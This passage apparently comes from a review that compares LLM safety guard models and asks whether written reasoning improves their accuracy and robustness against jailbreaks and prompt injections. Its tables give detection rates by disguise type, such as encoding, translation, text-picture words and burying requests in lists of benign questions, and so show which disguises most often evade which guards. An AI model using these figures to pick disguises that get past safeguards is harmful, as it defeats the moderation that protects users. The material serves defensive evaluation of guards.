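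*GuardReasoner* reports that its 8-billion-parameter model had an average F1 score of 84.09 across 13 benchmarks, compared with 63.25 for Llama Guard 3 8B. Both guards are built on Llama 3.1 8B, so the 20.84-point gap appears to measure what reasoning adds.

Refusal detection counts for a third of the average, and the gap there is 33.6 points. Llama Guard 3 labels content as safe or unsafe, which is a different task from recognising a refusal. The gap is 12.6 points on harmful prompts and 16.3 on harmful replies, an average of 14.4 for harm detection alone.

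GuardReasoner's developers trained versions without some of the ingredients, and these ablations explain most of the rest. The table gives average F1 over the three tasks.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuard data | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Rationales and labels, all four datasets | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| The same, then preference training on the guard's own hard samples | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
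| The same, then preference training on hard samples from several guards | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

The 8-billion-parameter version trained only on WildGuard's labels scored 78.9, which is 15.6 points above Llama Guard 3. So about three quarters of the headline gap appears without any reasoning. Different training data is the obvious explanation.

The measured benefit of rationales depends on the label-only baseline. Supervised training on rationales improved the 8B guard by 4.5 points over the version trained only on WildGuard and by 15.9 points over the version trained on all four datasets. The second comparison uses matching samples, which should make it fairer, but adding three datasets to WildGuard's made the label-only guard 11 points worse, mostly because its refusal detection fell from 87.7 to 56.6. *GuardReasoner* calls the two baselines comparable and doesn't explain the drop. A problem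 with that training run, or with mixing the datasets' labels, would inflate the apparent benefit of reasoning.

The two baselines agree more closely for the smaller guards, where rationales added 6 to 7 points at 1B and 8 to 9 at 3B. These gains are substantial, but the rationales brought in knowledge from GPT-4o, a much more capable model. Learning to reproduce them could have improved the guard's verdicts even if it then judged without writing any. No ablation tested a guard that was trained on rationales but answered directly. Na objects more generally that the reported gains of reasoning guards mix the effect of reasoning with differences in architecture, scale, data and training objective. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) and Na therefore each ran comparisons that kept the base model and training data the same.

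The evidence on robustness is weaker. *GuardReasoner* infers that its guard resists adversarial attacks better because its largest gains were on benchmarks that contain them, and cites a 5.4-point lead over GPT-4o on ToxicChat. But GuardReasoner had trained on ToxicChat's training set, and GPT-4o had no such training. On WildGuard's test prompts, which also include attacks, GuardReasoner 8B scored 89.2 and WildGuard, which writes no reasons, scored 88.9. WildGuard was slightly ahead on HarmBench replies, another set with adversarial prompts. These are all F1 scores on fixed test sets, not bypass rates.

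Three human annotators used GuardReasoner's explanations to re-examine cases where it disagreed with the benchmark's label, and corrected the labels they thought were wrong. The 8B guard's average F1 then rose from 84.1 to 91.0. The new figure is biased in GuardReasoner's favour because the annotators reviewed its apparent errors and could see its explanations, but such explanations may still be a practical way to find mistakes in a dataset.

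GuardReasoner 8B writes about 260 tokens per query, while the label-only version writes 17. Its developers measured 36 milliseconds per query for the reasoning version and 14 for the label-only one, a much smaller difference than the 27-fold one Liu and colleagues measured. The GuardReasoner test used software that processes many queries in parallel, so its figures probably reflect average throughput, and a user would wait longer than that for a single verdict.

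### gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning from a policy supplied at run time

GuardReasoner learns what counts as harmful from its training examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead receives a written policy along with the content, reasons about how the policy applies, and then gives a verdict. In the decomposition, the policy becomes part of x. OpenAI contrasts this with a traditional classifier, which isn't given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. An operator of gpt-oss-safeguard can change the policy by editing the text, without the retraining a traditional classifier would need.

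The two guards also learned to reason differently. gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. OpenAI rewarded Safety Reasoner for matching the judgements of human experts, so it didn't have to imitate another model's rationales. OpenAI also put no direct training pressure on the content of gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning. This lets the model find reasoning that works, but OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is meant to apply.

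OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and borderline examples. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best in early tests, although the model can handle about 10,000. Operators can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. They can also supply several policies at once, though this slightly lowers accuracy.

The guide suggests asking the model to decide first and then justify its decision in a sentence or two. The reasoning that can affect the verdict comes before this visible justification, in a separate channel, so an operator who wants to understand a mistake should read both.

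OpenAI tested the models on an internal set and two public ones:

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy, internal set | F1, OpenAI moderation set (2022) | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
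| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The scores in the first column understate how accurate the models are on each policy, because a model gets credit for an item only if its labels are right under every policy supplied with it. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would score 48%.

Both gpt-oss-safeguard models started from the general-purpose gpt-oss model of the same size, so each model's gain over its starting model in the table gives a fair idea of what training on policies added. That gain was 13.8 points of multi-policy accuracy for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller. The table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because all six models reason before they answer, and it doesn't measure evasion. When tested separately as chatbots, which is not their intended use, both gpt-oss-safeguard models were worse at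 resisting injected instructions than the models they started from.

Changing the policy without retraining is convenient, but it doesn't require written reasoning. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a single-pass classifier with 3 billion parameters that takes a yes-or-no question about the content, such as whether it promotes violence, and returns a score. Its training paired the same content with questions that did and didn't apply to it, so its answers had to depend on the question. It reached an F1 of 91.3 on a test with a new set of categories, although its developers built that test themselves. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that reads a full written policy and labels content in under 200 milliseconds. In the book club example, either model could be given the written rule against naming the murderer, but it would still have to connect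 the cake to that rule without writing down any steps.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning directly from a policy, and suggests that training one may be worth the effort for more complex risks. The user guide says that a classifier trained on only thousands of examples will probably do better.

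The other limit is that reasoning takes enough time and computing power that OpenAI finds it hard to apply it to all the content on a platform. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

OpenAI recommends the reasoning approach mainly for new or changing harms, for subtle subjects that small classifiers handle badly, and for developers who lack enough labelled examples. New jailbreaks resemble the last case, because no labelled examples of them exist yet. Reasoning could therefore help more against new jailbreaks than its accuracy on ordinary content suggests, but OpenAI's published tests of gpt-oss-safeguard as a classifier don't include any new jailbreaks.

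## Comparisons that change only the reasoning

*Safety Through Reasoning*, a paper from NVIDIA researchers, compares guards that differ in little except the rationales. The researchers trained them from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on the same dataset, WildGuardMix. One guard learned to output the labels directly, while another learned to write a rationale first. The example rationales came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, which was given the correct labels beforehand. The researchers repeated the main experiments with a smaller base model, Gemma 3 4B.

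They ran nine tests of ordinary safety classification, five on prompts and four on replies. They also ran two tests of custom policies, DynaGuardrail and CoSA, where the guard must apply rules it wasn't trained on. DynaGuardrail includes bans on financial and tax advice, and CoSA covers settings where the usual rules don't hold, such as a game that allows slurs.

| Average F1 | Llama, safety | Llama, custom policies | Gemma, safety | Gemma, custom policies |
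|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels only | 83.2 | 84.5 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| Trained on full rationales | 84.1 | 87.8 | 83.0 | 83.4 |
| Trained on one-sentence rationales | 84.1 | 85.4 | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| Trained in both modes, reasoning off | 84.7 | 85.5 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| Trained in both modes, reasoning on | 84.6 | 86.8 | 83.0 | 83.5 |

Full rationales raised Llama's score on the nine safety tests by 0.9 points, but two tests account for all of that gain. One is a set of moderation examples from OpenAI, and the other contains replies to prompts that merely sound alarming. On the other seven, the guard with rationales averaged 0.7 points lower than the guard without them.

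A gap of 0.9 points could also be partly luck. When the reasoning guard judged the same items four times, the standard deviation was 0.2 points, but that covers only the randomness in its output. The standard deviation was 0.5 points across guards trained on four different random samples of 5,000 examples. The main comparison appears to use one training run per guard.

The gain of 3.3 points on custom policies is more convincing, at least for Llama. Most of it came from CoSA, where F1 rose from 81.8 to 88.2, with a standard deviation of 2.0 between repeated runs. The DynaGuardrail score barely changed. Gemma gained only 0.3 points on custom policies, less than it gained on the ordinary safety tests, although *Safety Through Reasoning* presents the Gemma results as confirming the trend.

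### What remains when the guard stops writing

The last two rows of the table come from a guard that can work with or without reasoning. The researchers split the training examples at random, kept the rationales for half of them and used only the labels for the rest. A marker at the start of each example indicated whether to produce a rationale, and an operator can later use the same marker to switch reasoning on or off.

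The Llama version scored 84.7 on the safety tests with reasoning off and 84.6 with it on, while the guard trained only on labels scored 83.2. So training on rationales improved the Llama guard's verdicts, but writing out rationales at the time of use added nothing. GuardReasoner's ablations did not include a guard trained on rationales but run with reasoning off. The result agrees with ThinkGuard's, where training on critiques raised average F1 even though the guard gave its verdict before writing any.

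The gain splits differently for Gemma. Training in both modes raised its score from 80.7 to 81.6 with reasoning off, and switching reasoning on raised it to 83.0. More than half of the gain depended on writing the rationale. It's hard to say which result is typical from only two base models.

Training on rationales might help a guard that no longer writes them, for at least two reasons. A rationale gives the model hundreds of tokens to learn from per example, compared with a few for a label, and many of those tokens are about which parts of the text matter. The rationales also transfer some of DeepSeek-R1's knowledge to the guard, as GPT-4o's did for GuardReasoner, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the reasoning itself helped.

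Rationale length made little difference on the safety tests. Full rationales averaged about 300 tokens, and the one-sentence summaries that DeepSeek-R1 wrote of them averaged about 15. Both gave the Llama guard an F1 of 84.1. This counts against the idea that a guard benefits mainly from the extra sequential computation of writing, because shortening the text by 95% should have removed most of that benefit. On custom policies, the Llama guard lost 2.4 points with shorter rationales, while the Gemma guard lost none. The Llama result fits Na's view that reasoning is more useful when a guard has to work through unfamiliar rules.

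Short rationales add much less processing time than full ones. The Llama guard without reasoning took 19 milliseconds per item on eight graphics processors. Full rationales increased the average time by 171%, and one-sentence rationales by 35%.

The guard also needed fewer examples when it was trained on rationales. With 5,000 examples, it reached an F1 of 84.2, slightly above the label-only guard trained on the full dataset. This could help when a new jailbreak appears and an operator has few examples of it, although the study did not test that case.

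### Jailbreaks and injected instructions in the NVIDIA tests

Averages over ordinary content reveal little about evasion, but four of the study's test sets include adversarial material.

| F1 | Llama, labels only | Llama, full rationales | Gemma, labels only | Gemma, full rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix prompts | 88.5 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 87.0 |
| WildGuardMix replies | 77.1 | 78.5 | 74.8 | 77.1 |
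| JailbreakBench replies | 86.1 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 87.1 |
| DynaGuardrail, prompt injection | 92.0 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 91.6 |

Rationales lowered the score on three of the four sets for Llama and raised it on three of the four for Gemma. The largest change was Gemma's gain of 9 points on prompt injection, but results from other Gemma models weaken it as evidence for reasoning. Gemma without any fine-tuning scored 86.7 on this set, so training on labels alone had made it worse. The version trained in both modes scored 91.8 with reasoning off, so a guard could avoid this drop without writing a rationale.

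All of these are fixed attack sets, the scores are F1 rather than bypass rates, and WildGuardMix contains plain prompts alongside the disguised ones. The study shows that rationales don't reliably help with familiar attacks, but it doesn't compare the two guards against an attacker who keeps adjusting.

### Switching reasoning off in released guards

ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) tests two 8-billion-parameter guard models, the one it describes and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, each with and without reasoning. Each model uses the same weights in both modes. The paper reports recall and the false-positive rate as well as F1, which makes its comparisons easier to interpret.

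The main attack test combined ten public sets of jailbreaks and prompt injections, totaling 18,073 items. A second test used records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks, with attacks hidden in places such as tool inputs or the agent's memory.

| Guard | Test | Attacks caught, reasoning off | Attacks caught, reasoning on | False-positive rate, off | False-positive rate, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
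| AprielGuard 8B | Ten public sets | 92% | 91% | 11% | 11% |
| AprielGuard 8B | Agent records | 91% | 84% | 1% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Ten public sets | 81% | 69% | 12% | 12% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Agent records | 21% | 17% | 6% | 6% |

Reasoning lowered recall in every row and never lowered the false-positive rate. AprielGuard's one-point drop on the public sets means little because the figures are rounded. Granite Guardian missed 31% of the attacks with reasoning on and 19% with it off, a 12-point drop in recall that is far too large to be chance on a test of this size.

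This is the most direct evidence so far against the claim that writing reasons makes a guard harder to evade, because the comparison changes nothing else and the false-positive rates match. However, the figures measure recall, not bypass rates. ServiceNow also built the agent test, and AprielGuard's training included agent workflows, so the test is a poor basis for ranking the two guards. This is less of a problem when comparing the same guard with and without written reasons.

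The table doesn't show why reasoning hurt. A guard might write a rationale that accepts the attacker's framing, as in the book club example, and then give a matching verdict. Poor training on rationales could also be the cause. For AprielGuard, ServiceNow had language models write explanations for labels it had already assigned, mainly to make the guard's decisions easier to interpret. Training on explanations written for that purpose may do little to teach a guard to work out whether a disguised request is harmful.

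### A judge that does better when it thinks

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, a study of automated judges. They tested Qwen3 models that can either reason in text before answering or answer at once. The judge had to choose the better of two replies to a user's request, and it saw every pair in both orders.

The table gives accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model on the four parts of RewardBench, a standard test for this task.

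| Part of the test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult conversation | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning problems | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Thinking helped a lot on reasoning problems but only modestly on safety. In a separate breakdown of the safety items, thinking corrected 6.2% of the verdicts and changed 2.7% from right to wrong. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, thinking changed safety accuracy by only 0.1 points.

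Giving the judge a detailed rubric worked better than letting it think. With thinking off, a list of what counts as a proper refusal or a harmful reply raised the 4-billion-parameter model's safety accuracy to 95.3% and took less computation than thinking. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judgements depend on following specific criteria, which a checklist supplies more reliably than open-ended reasoning. Their main results do not include the rubric with thinking on, so combining the two might work better than either alone.

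To measure robustness, they took 1,000 items and added something that shouldn't affect the choice. They then counted how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its original verdict. They used six changes:

- swapping the order of the two replies
- claiming that 90% of people preferred one of them
- attributing a reply to a well-known AI system or a human expert
- giving the writer of a reply a demographic identity
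- adding an irrelevant story about the writer
- lengthening the worse reply, on items where the answer could be checked

Averaged over all six changes, the verdict stayed the same 85% of the time with thinking off and 91% with thinking on. Consistency improved most on the lengthened replies, from 74% to 83%. On safety items, where the researchers used only the first five changes, it rose from 92% to 94%.

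A judge that keeps choosing the wrong reply is perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't measure accuracy. Both modes also sampled their output at random, so some verdicts would probably have changed even without an added cue.

Telling a judge that most people prefer a reply is a lot like telling a guard that everyone at the party has finished the book. Both are unsupported statements meant to influence the verdict. Thinking made the judge less likely to be swayed, which is some evidence that reasoning can help a model ignore irrelevant claims.

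But a judge has an easier task. It only has to pick the better of two replies, while a guard has to classify a single text as safe or unsafe. A judge also has no false-positive rate to control. And the six changes were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how a thinking judge would respond if someone tried one claim after another until one worked.

Qwen3's developers had also already trained the models to reason for general use. Guards often learn to reason from a narrower set of rationales, and how they learn may matter as much as whether they reason.

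### How training can drown out the verdict

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) tested the effect of the training method directly in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. Their guard, ARBITER, writes the most plausible innocent reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and then briefly compares the two before giving its verdict. The format is meant to stop the guard from settling on one interpretation too early, which many disguised prompts can cause.

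ARBITER's rationales came from its own base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which generated them from the prompts without the labels. So unlike GuardReasoner and the NVIDIA guards, ARBITER gained no knowledge from a larger model through its rationales.

Ordinary fine-tuning averages the error over every token in the output:

L = (1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ −log P(tᵢ | everything before tᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and tᵢ is the i-th token. ARBITER's output contains up to 88 tokens of reasoning and only a couple that state the verdict, so the verdict contributes very little to L. Islam and colleagues instead average the error within each part of the output and then add the parts together. With three of its six terms left out for brevity, the loss is

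L = 0.1 × L_reasoning + 1.0 × L_label + 1.0 × L_evidence + …

where L_evidence covers the phrases that the guard quotes from the prompt to justify an "unsafe" verdict. A mistake in the label now costs the same however long the rationale is.

They trained each version on three datasets in turn and tested it on all three. Averaging F1 over the nine combinations gives:

| Output | Ordinary loss | Loss averaged by part |
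|---|---|---|
| Verdict without reasoning | 78.3 | not reported |
| One line of reasoning, then verdict | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Two readings and a comparison, then verdict | 73.4 | 79.9 |

With the ordinary loss, adding reasoning made the guard worse in 17 of 18 comparisons. Changing the loss recovered 9.2 points for the simple form of reasoning and 6.5 for ARBITER's. The final advantage over a guard with no reasoning was only 1.5 points, and it may not be due to reasoning. The guard without reasoning also outputs evidence phrases and formatting around its label, so the new loss might have improved it too.

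These results make any single comparison of guards with and without reasoning harder to trust. A reasoning guard may do poorly because its training put too little weight on the verdict, or do well because the label-only guard had a worse training recipe.

Two annotators read 200 outputs from the finished guard, ARBITER, and found that in about 15% of them the written comparison supported a different verdict from the one that followed.

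### Reasoning in hidden states

In October 2026 the same researchers, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, tested whether ARBITER's reasoning had to be in words. Their paper, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, presents LR-GUARD, which adds 32 special tokens after the prompt. Eight stand for the innocent reading, eight for the harmful one and sixteen for the comparison. The guard processes these tokens in one pass along with the prompt, rather than generating them, and then gives its verdict.

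During training, LR-GUARD learned to make the vectors at those positions resemble the ones ARBITER produces while writing the corresponding text. It also learned from the correct labels and, where ARBITER had answered correctly, from ARBITER's probabilities. A separate component can turn the hidden vectors back into readable reasons on request, but it runs after the verdict and can't affect it.

The researchers tested both guards on WildJailbreak, a fixed set of disguised harmful prompts and similar-looking harmless ones. They took AprielGuard's figures from its own developers.

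| Guard | Reasoning | F1 | Recall | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR-GUARD | hidden | 97.85 | 96.70% | 3.30% | 9.05% |
| ARBITER | written | 97.64 | 96.15% | 3.85% | 7.62% |
| AprielGuard | written or none | 96 | 96% | 4% | 31% |

WildJailbreak's test set has 2,210 prompts, and the published rates fit a split of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless. On that split, LR-GUARD missed fewer harmful prompts than ARBITER (66 versus 77) but wrongly flagged more harmless ones (19 versus 16). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

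The split also makes F1 nearly useless here, because a guard that flagged every prompt would score 95.0, only a point below AprielGuard. AprielGuard's false-positive rate is more informative, but some of those false positives may be correct under its own rules. ServiceNow used WildJailbreak to test detection of adversarial attacks, and AprielGuard's definition of an attack includes attempts at manipulation that ask for nothing harmful.

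Training differs too. LR-GUARD and ARBITER share a base model and were both trained on WildGuardMix, whose developers also made WildJailbreak. AprielGuard has a different base model and was trained only on synthetic data. LR-GUARD and ARBITER are much more closely matched, although LR-GUARD had the advantage of also being trained using a finished ARBITER.

The two guards performed almost equally across the nine combinations of training and test data, with an average F1 of 79.8 for LR-GUARD and 79.6 for ARBITER. The standard deviation over three training runs ranged from about 0.1 to 1.1 points for individual combinations.

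The difference in speed is large:

| Time per prompt | ARBITER | LR-GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, verdict only | 9,360 ms | 70 ms |
| One at a time, verdict and evidence | 9,821 ms | 505 ms |
| Batches of 50, verdict only | 558 ms | 25 ms |
| Batches of 50, verdict and evidence | 664 ms | 61 ms |

The 133-to-1 ratio for single verdicts is probably due in part to slow software. ARBITER needed over nine seconds to write fewer than 90 tokens of reasoning, while GuardReasoner-8B, which writes about 260 tokens, took 0.8 seconds in Liu and colleagues' timings. The batch figures are a better guide. LR-GUARD takes 61 milliseconds per prompt, about the same as the 67 milliseconds for the guard without reasoning that Islam and colleagues timed alongside ARBITER.

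LR-GUARD's 32 tokens let the model do more computation but don't add sequential steps, because they all pass through the layers together, like the rows of dots in the filler experiments. If disguised prompts in WildJailbreak required a long chain of inferences, ARBITER should have done better by writing its reasoning step by step, but it had no clear advantage.

The hidden vectors affect the verdict. When the researchers replaced them with vectors from a prompt with the opposite label, LR-GUARD generally became less confident in the correct answer. This doesn't show that LR-GUARD needs the vectors, since a guard trained without the extra tokens could learn to store the same information elsewhere. Training a copy of LR-GUARD in the same way but without the 32 tokens would show whether they add anything beyond what the guard learned from ARBITER.

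## Comparisons of many guard models on disguised requests

Large benchmarks cover far more guards and disguises than the matched comparisons do, but the guards in them also differ in size, training and many other ways, so it is harder to say why one guard does better than another.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were specialised guards, such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. The others were general-purpose models prompted to act as guards, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

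The main jailbreak test used 720 plainly worded requests, 620 harmful and 100 harmless, each disguised in nine ways. Eight of the nine were fixed techniques, and the ninth was one of five kinds of role-play or persuasion, for 13 techniques in all. Dropping 74 bad translations left 6,406 samples. The evaluation also included a set of 9,069 prompts that often combine several disguises, and two public collections, WildJailbreak and In-the-Wild. It excluded attacks optimised against a particular model.

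The disguised harmless requests make this test more informative than the small Llama Guard test described earlier, which had none.

The researchers told every general model to output only 1 if the prompt was harmful and 0 if it was not. They switched reasoning off or set it to the lowest level available, because it would have made these models even slower and more expensive. So the benchmark compares general models with specialised ones, and was not designed to test whether reasoning helps.

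The jailbreak tests compared 14 general models with five detectors specifically for jailbreaks and prompt injections. They also left out most of the well-known guards, including Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard.

### General models against dedicated detectors

The table shows some of the results, averaged over the jailbreak sets.

| System | Type | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Time per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
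|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | general | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s | $1.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b | general | 88.2% | 14.7% | 2.46 s | $0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini | general | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 s | $0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general | 77.7% | 14.4% | 2.03 s | $1.25 |
| Lakera Guard | dedicated | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | free tier |
| PIGuard | dedicated | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 s | $0.07 |
| LLM Guard | dedicated | 63.4% | 50.4% | 0.02 s | $0.01 |

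General models had a median false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for dedicated detectors. They also had the higher median detection rate on three of the four sets. However, their median time per prompt was 37 times as long, and the closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much.

Lakera Guard has the highest detection rate in the table, but on WildJailbreak it flagged 99.0% of the harmful prompts and 96.2% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts there barely distinguish between the two. This is partly because Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request as benign even when it comes in a jailbreak wrapper, whereas a detector designed to catch any manipulation attempt would count it as an attack. The same issue came up with AprielGuard's false-positive rate on WildJailbreak.

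The dedicated detectors did better on In-the-Wild, a set of 1,364 jailbreaks that real users wrote. Their median detection rate works out to 92%, against 73% for the general models. These jailbreaks have been public since at least 2024, so developers could have trained the detectors on them. The set also has no harmless prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

Combining disguises mostly increased false alarms. As the number of disguises in a prompt went from one to three or more, the general models' median detection rate rose from 85% to 88%, while their median false-positive rate rose from 3% to 23%. However, all the harmless prompts in that set are versions of a single sentence, so the false-positive rates are a rough guide at best.

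### Results by type of disguise

The averages hide large differences between disguises. These are the medians on the main jailbreak set.

| Disguise | Harmful caught, general models | Harmful caught, dedicated detectors | Harmless flagged, general models | Harmless flagged, dedicated detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded characters | 91% | 55% | 2% | 43% |
| Translation into a less common language | 80% | 17% | 0% | 8% |
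| Request inside a data or markup structure | 96% | 89% | 44% | 82% |
| Words drawn as pictures made of text characters | 10% | 43% | 1% | 44% |
| Sensitive words broken up | 91% | 38% | 1% | 51% |
| Meaningless text added at the end | 91% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Role-play and persuasion | 86% | 71% | 17% | 70% |
| Request at the end of a list of harmless questions | 92% | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| Request in the middle of a list of harmless questions | 89% | 7% | 1% | 5% |

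The dedicated detectors seem to respond more to a prompt's form than to the request it contains. They flag most role-play prompts, harmful or not, and miss nearly all harmful requests placed in a list of ordinary questions, a format that doesn't look like an attack.

Even the general models have this problem with some formats. Their median false-positive rate was 44% for harmless requests inside a data or markup structure, so the 96% detection rate in that row is less impressive than it looks.

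Hardly any system could read text drawn as pictures. LLM Guard flagged every harmful request in that format, but also every harmless one. PIGuard flagged 90% of the harmful requests and 88% of the harmless ones.

More surprisingly, most of the general models did well on encoded characters, even though they were supposedly writing only a single digit, with no room to decode the text first.

### How much the general models really wrote

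Some of the models probably generated more than that. Waibl and colleagues calculated each model's cost from the tokens it used and the provider's list prices, so token use can be estimated from cost. Mistral charges the same for input and output on its two smallest models here, and their costs correspond to about 390 tokens per prompt in total. If the other models' input was about as long, any cost beyond the price of that input must come from text they generated.

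Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, cost $1.14 per 1,000 prompts. The input, at 390 tokens per prompt, accounts for only $0.12 of that. The remaining $1.02 would pay for about 410 output tokens per prompt, far more than a single-digit answer needs, so the model was presumably reasoning before it answered.

The table applies this estimate to the OpenAI, Google and Mistral models and compares it with their results on encoded requests.

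| Model | Estimated tokens written per prompt | Encoded harmful requests caught | Encoded harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 410 | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 260 | 74% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 130 | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 110 | 94% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25 | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | under 5 | 92% | 2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | under 5 | 53% | 7% |
| Ministral 14B | under 5 | 30% | 24% |
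| GPT-5-mini | under 5 | 29% | 1% |
| Ministral 3B | under 5 | 78% | 66% |

Four of the five models that apparently wrote something caught over 90% of the encoded requests with almost no false alarms. The exception, gpt-oss-20b, often wrote a refusal instead of a label, and its score excludes those prompts. Among the models that wrote almost nothing, only GPT-5.4 did as well as those four.

GPT-5-nano caught 94% of encoded requests and GPT-5-mini caught 29%, even though nano is cheaper and presumably smaller. Their false-positive rates were nearly the same, so a difference in threshold can't explain the gap. Most likely, nano decoded the text in its hidden reasoning, while mini had to classify it in one pass.

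Nano's advantage on other disguises was smaller or came with many more false alarms. It flagged 59% of harmless requests inside a data or markup structure, compared with 1% for mini. Reasoning also didn't help much with words drawn as pictures, where Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 19% and GPT-5-nano 9%.

This fits the earlier prediction that reasoning should help most with disguises a model can undo in several steps but not in one. GPT-5.4's result suggests that a more capable model can manage without the extra steps. But the token counts are estimates, and the models differ in more than how much they wrote. Confirming the effect would require running GPT-5-mini on the same prompts with more reasoning.

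The table omits Claude and Grok. Anthropic's own classifiers blocked nearly a fifth of the prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which means that many of the verdicts recorded for Claude came from those classifiers instead of the model. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast caught 94% of encoded harmful requests but flagged 27% of the harmless ones.

### A broader claim from 2025

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) drew a stronger conclusion from an earlier version of the benchmark in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. They asked general models whether prompts were harmful and compared the answers with those of five specialised systems. GPT-4 did best overall, and they concluded that detecting a wide range of misuse requires the general capabilities of LLMs.

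The five specialised systems were a weak basis for such a broad claim. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard screen for jailbreak patterns, so they unsurprisingly missed nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. NVIDIA's NeMo, the best of the five, was itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. Mariaccia and colleagues did caution that their findings might not apply to other specialised systems. They also did not evaluate chain-of-thought reasoning.

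In BELLS-O, guards trained for content moderation matched the general models on plain requests. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. By median, the specialised systems were about five times as fast.

Two dedicated detectors also led on prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a false-positive rate of 14.4%. No general model caught more than 69.2%. Most of that gap comes from one of the two test sets, where many injected instructions ask for nothing harmful, so a general model that correctly answers "not harmful" is marked wrong. On the other set, GPT-5.2 caught 96.0% and PIGuard 99.0%.

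The 2025 claim holds up only for requests disguised as jailbreaks, where general models are better than dedicated detectors at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Even this rests on a comparison with just five detectors, because the guards that did best on plain requests were not tested on jailbreaks.

### Ten guards on familiar and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten specialised guards on 1,445 prompts. He wrote 145 of these for the study, 135 harmful and 10 harmless, and took the others from public datasets. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as business or academic research.

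Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, far too small to explain the fall.

However, the public group has a much larger share of harmless prompts. It only reaches its stated size of 1,300 if it includes 500 harmless conversations, while 93% of the new prompts are harmful. A guard that passes nearly everything will therefore score much higher on the public group. To remove this effect, the last two columns below give estimated detection rates on harmful prompts alone, based on Young's overall figures for harmful and harmless prompts.

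| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

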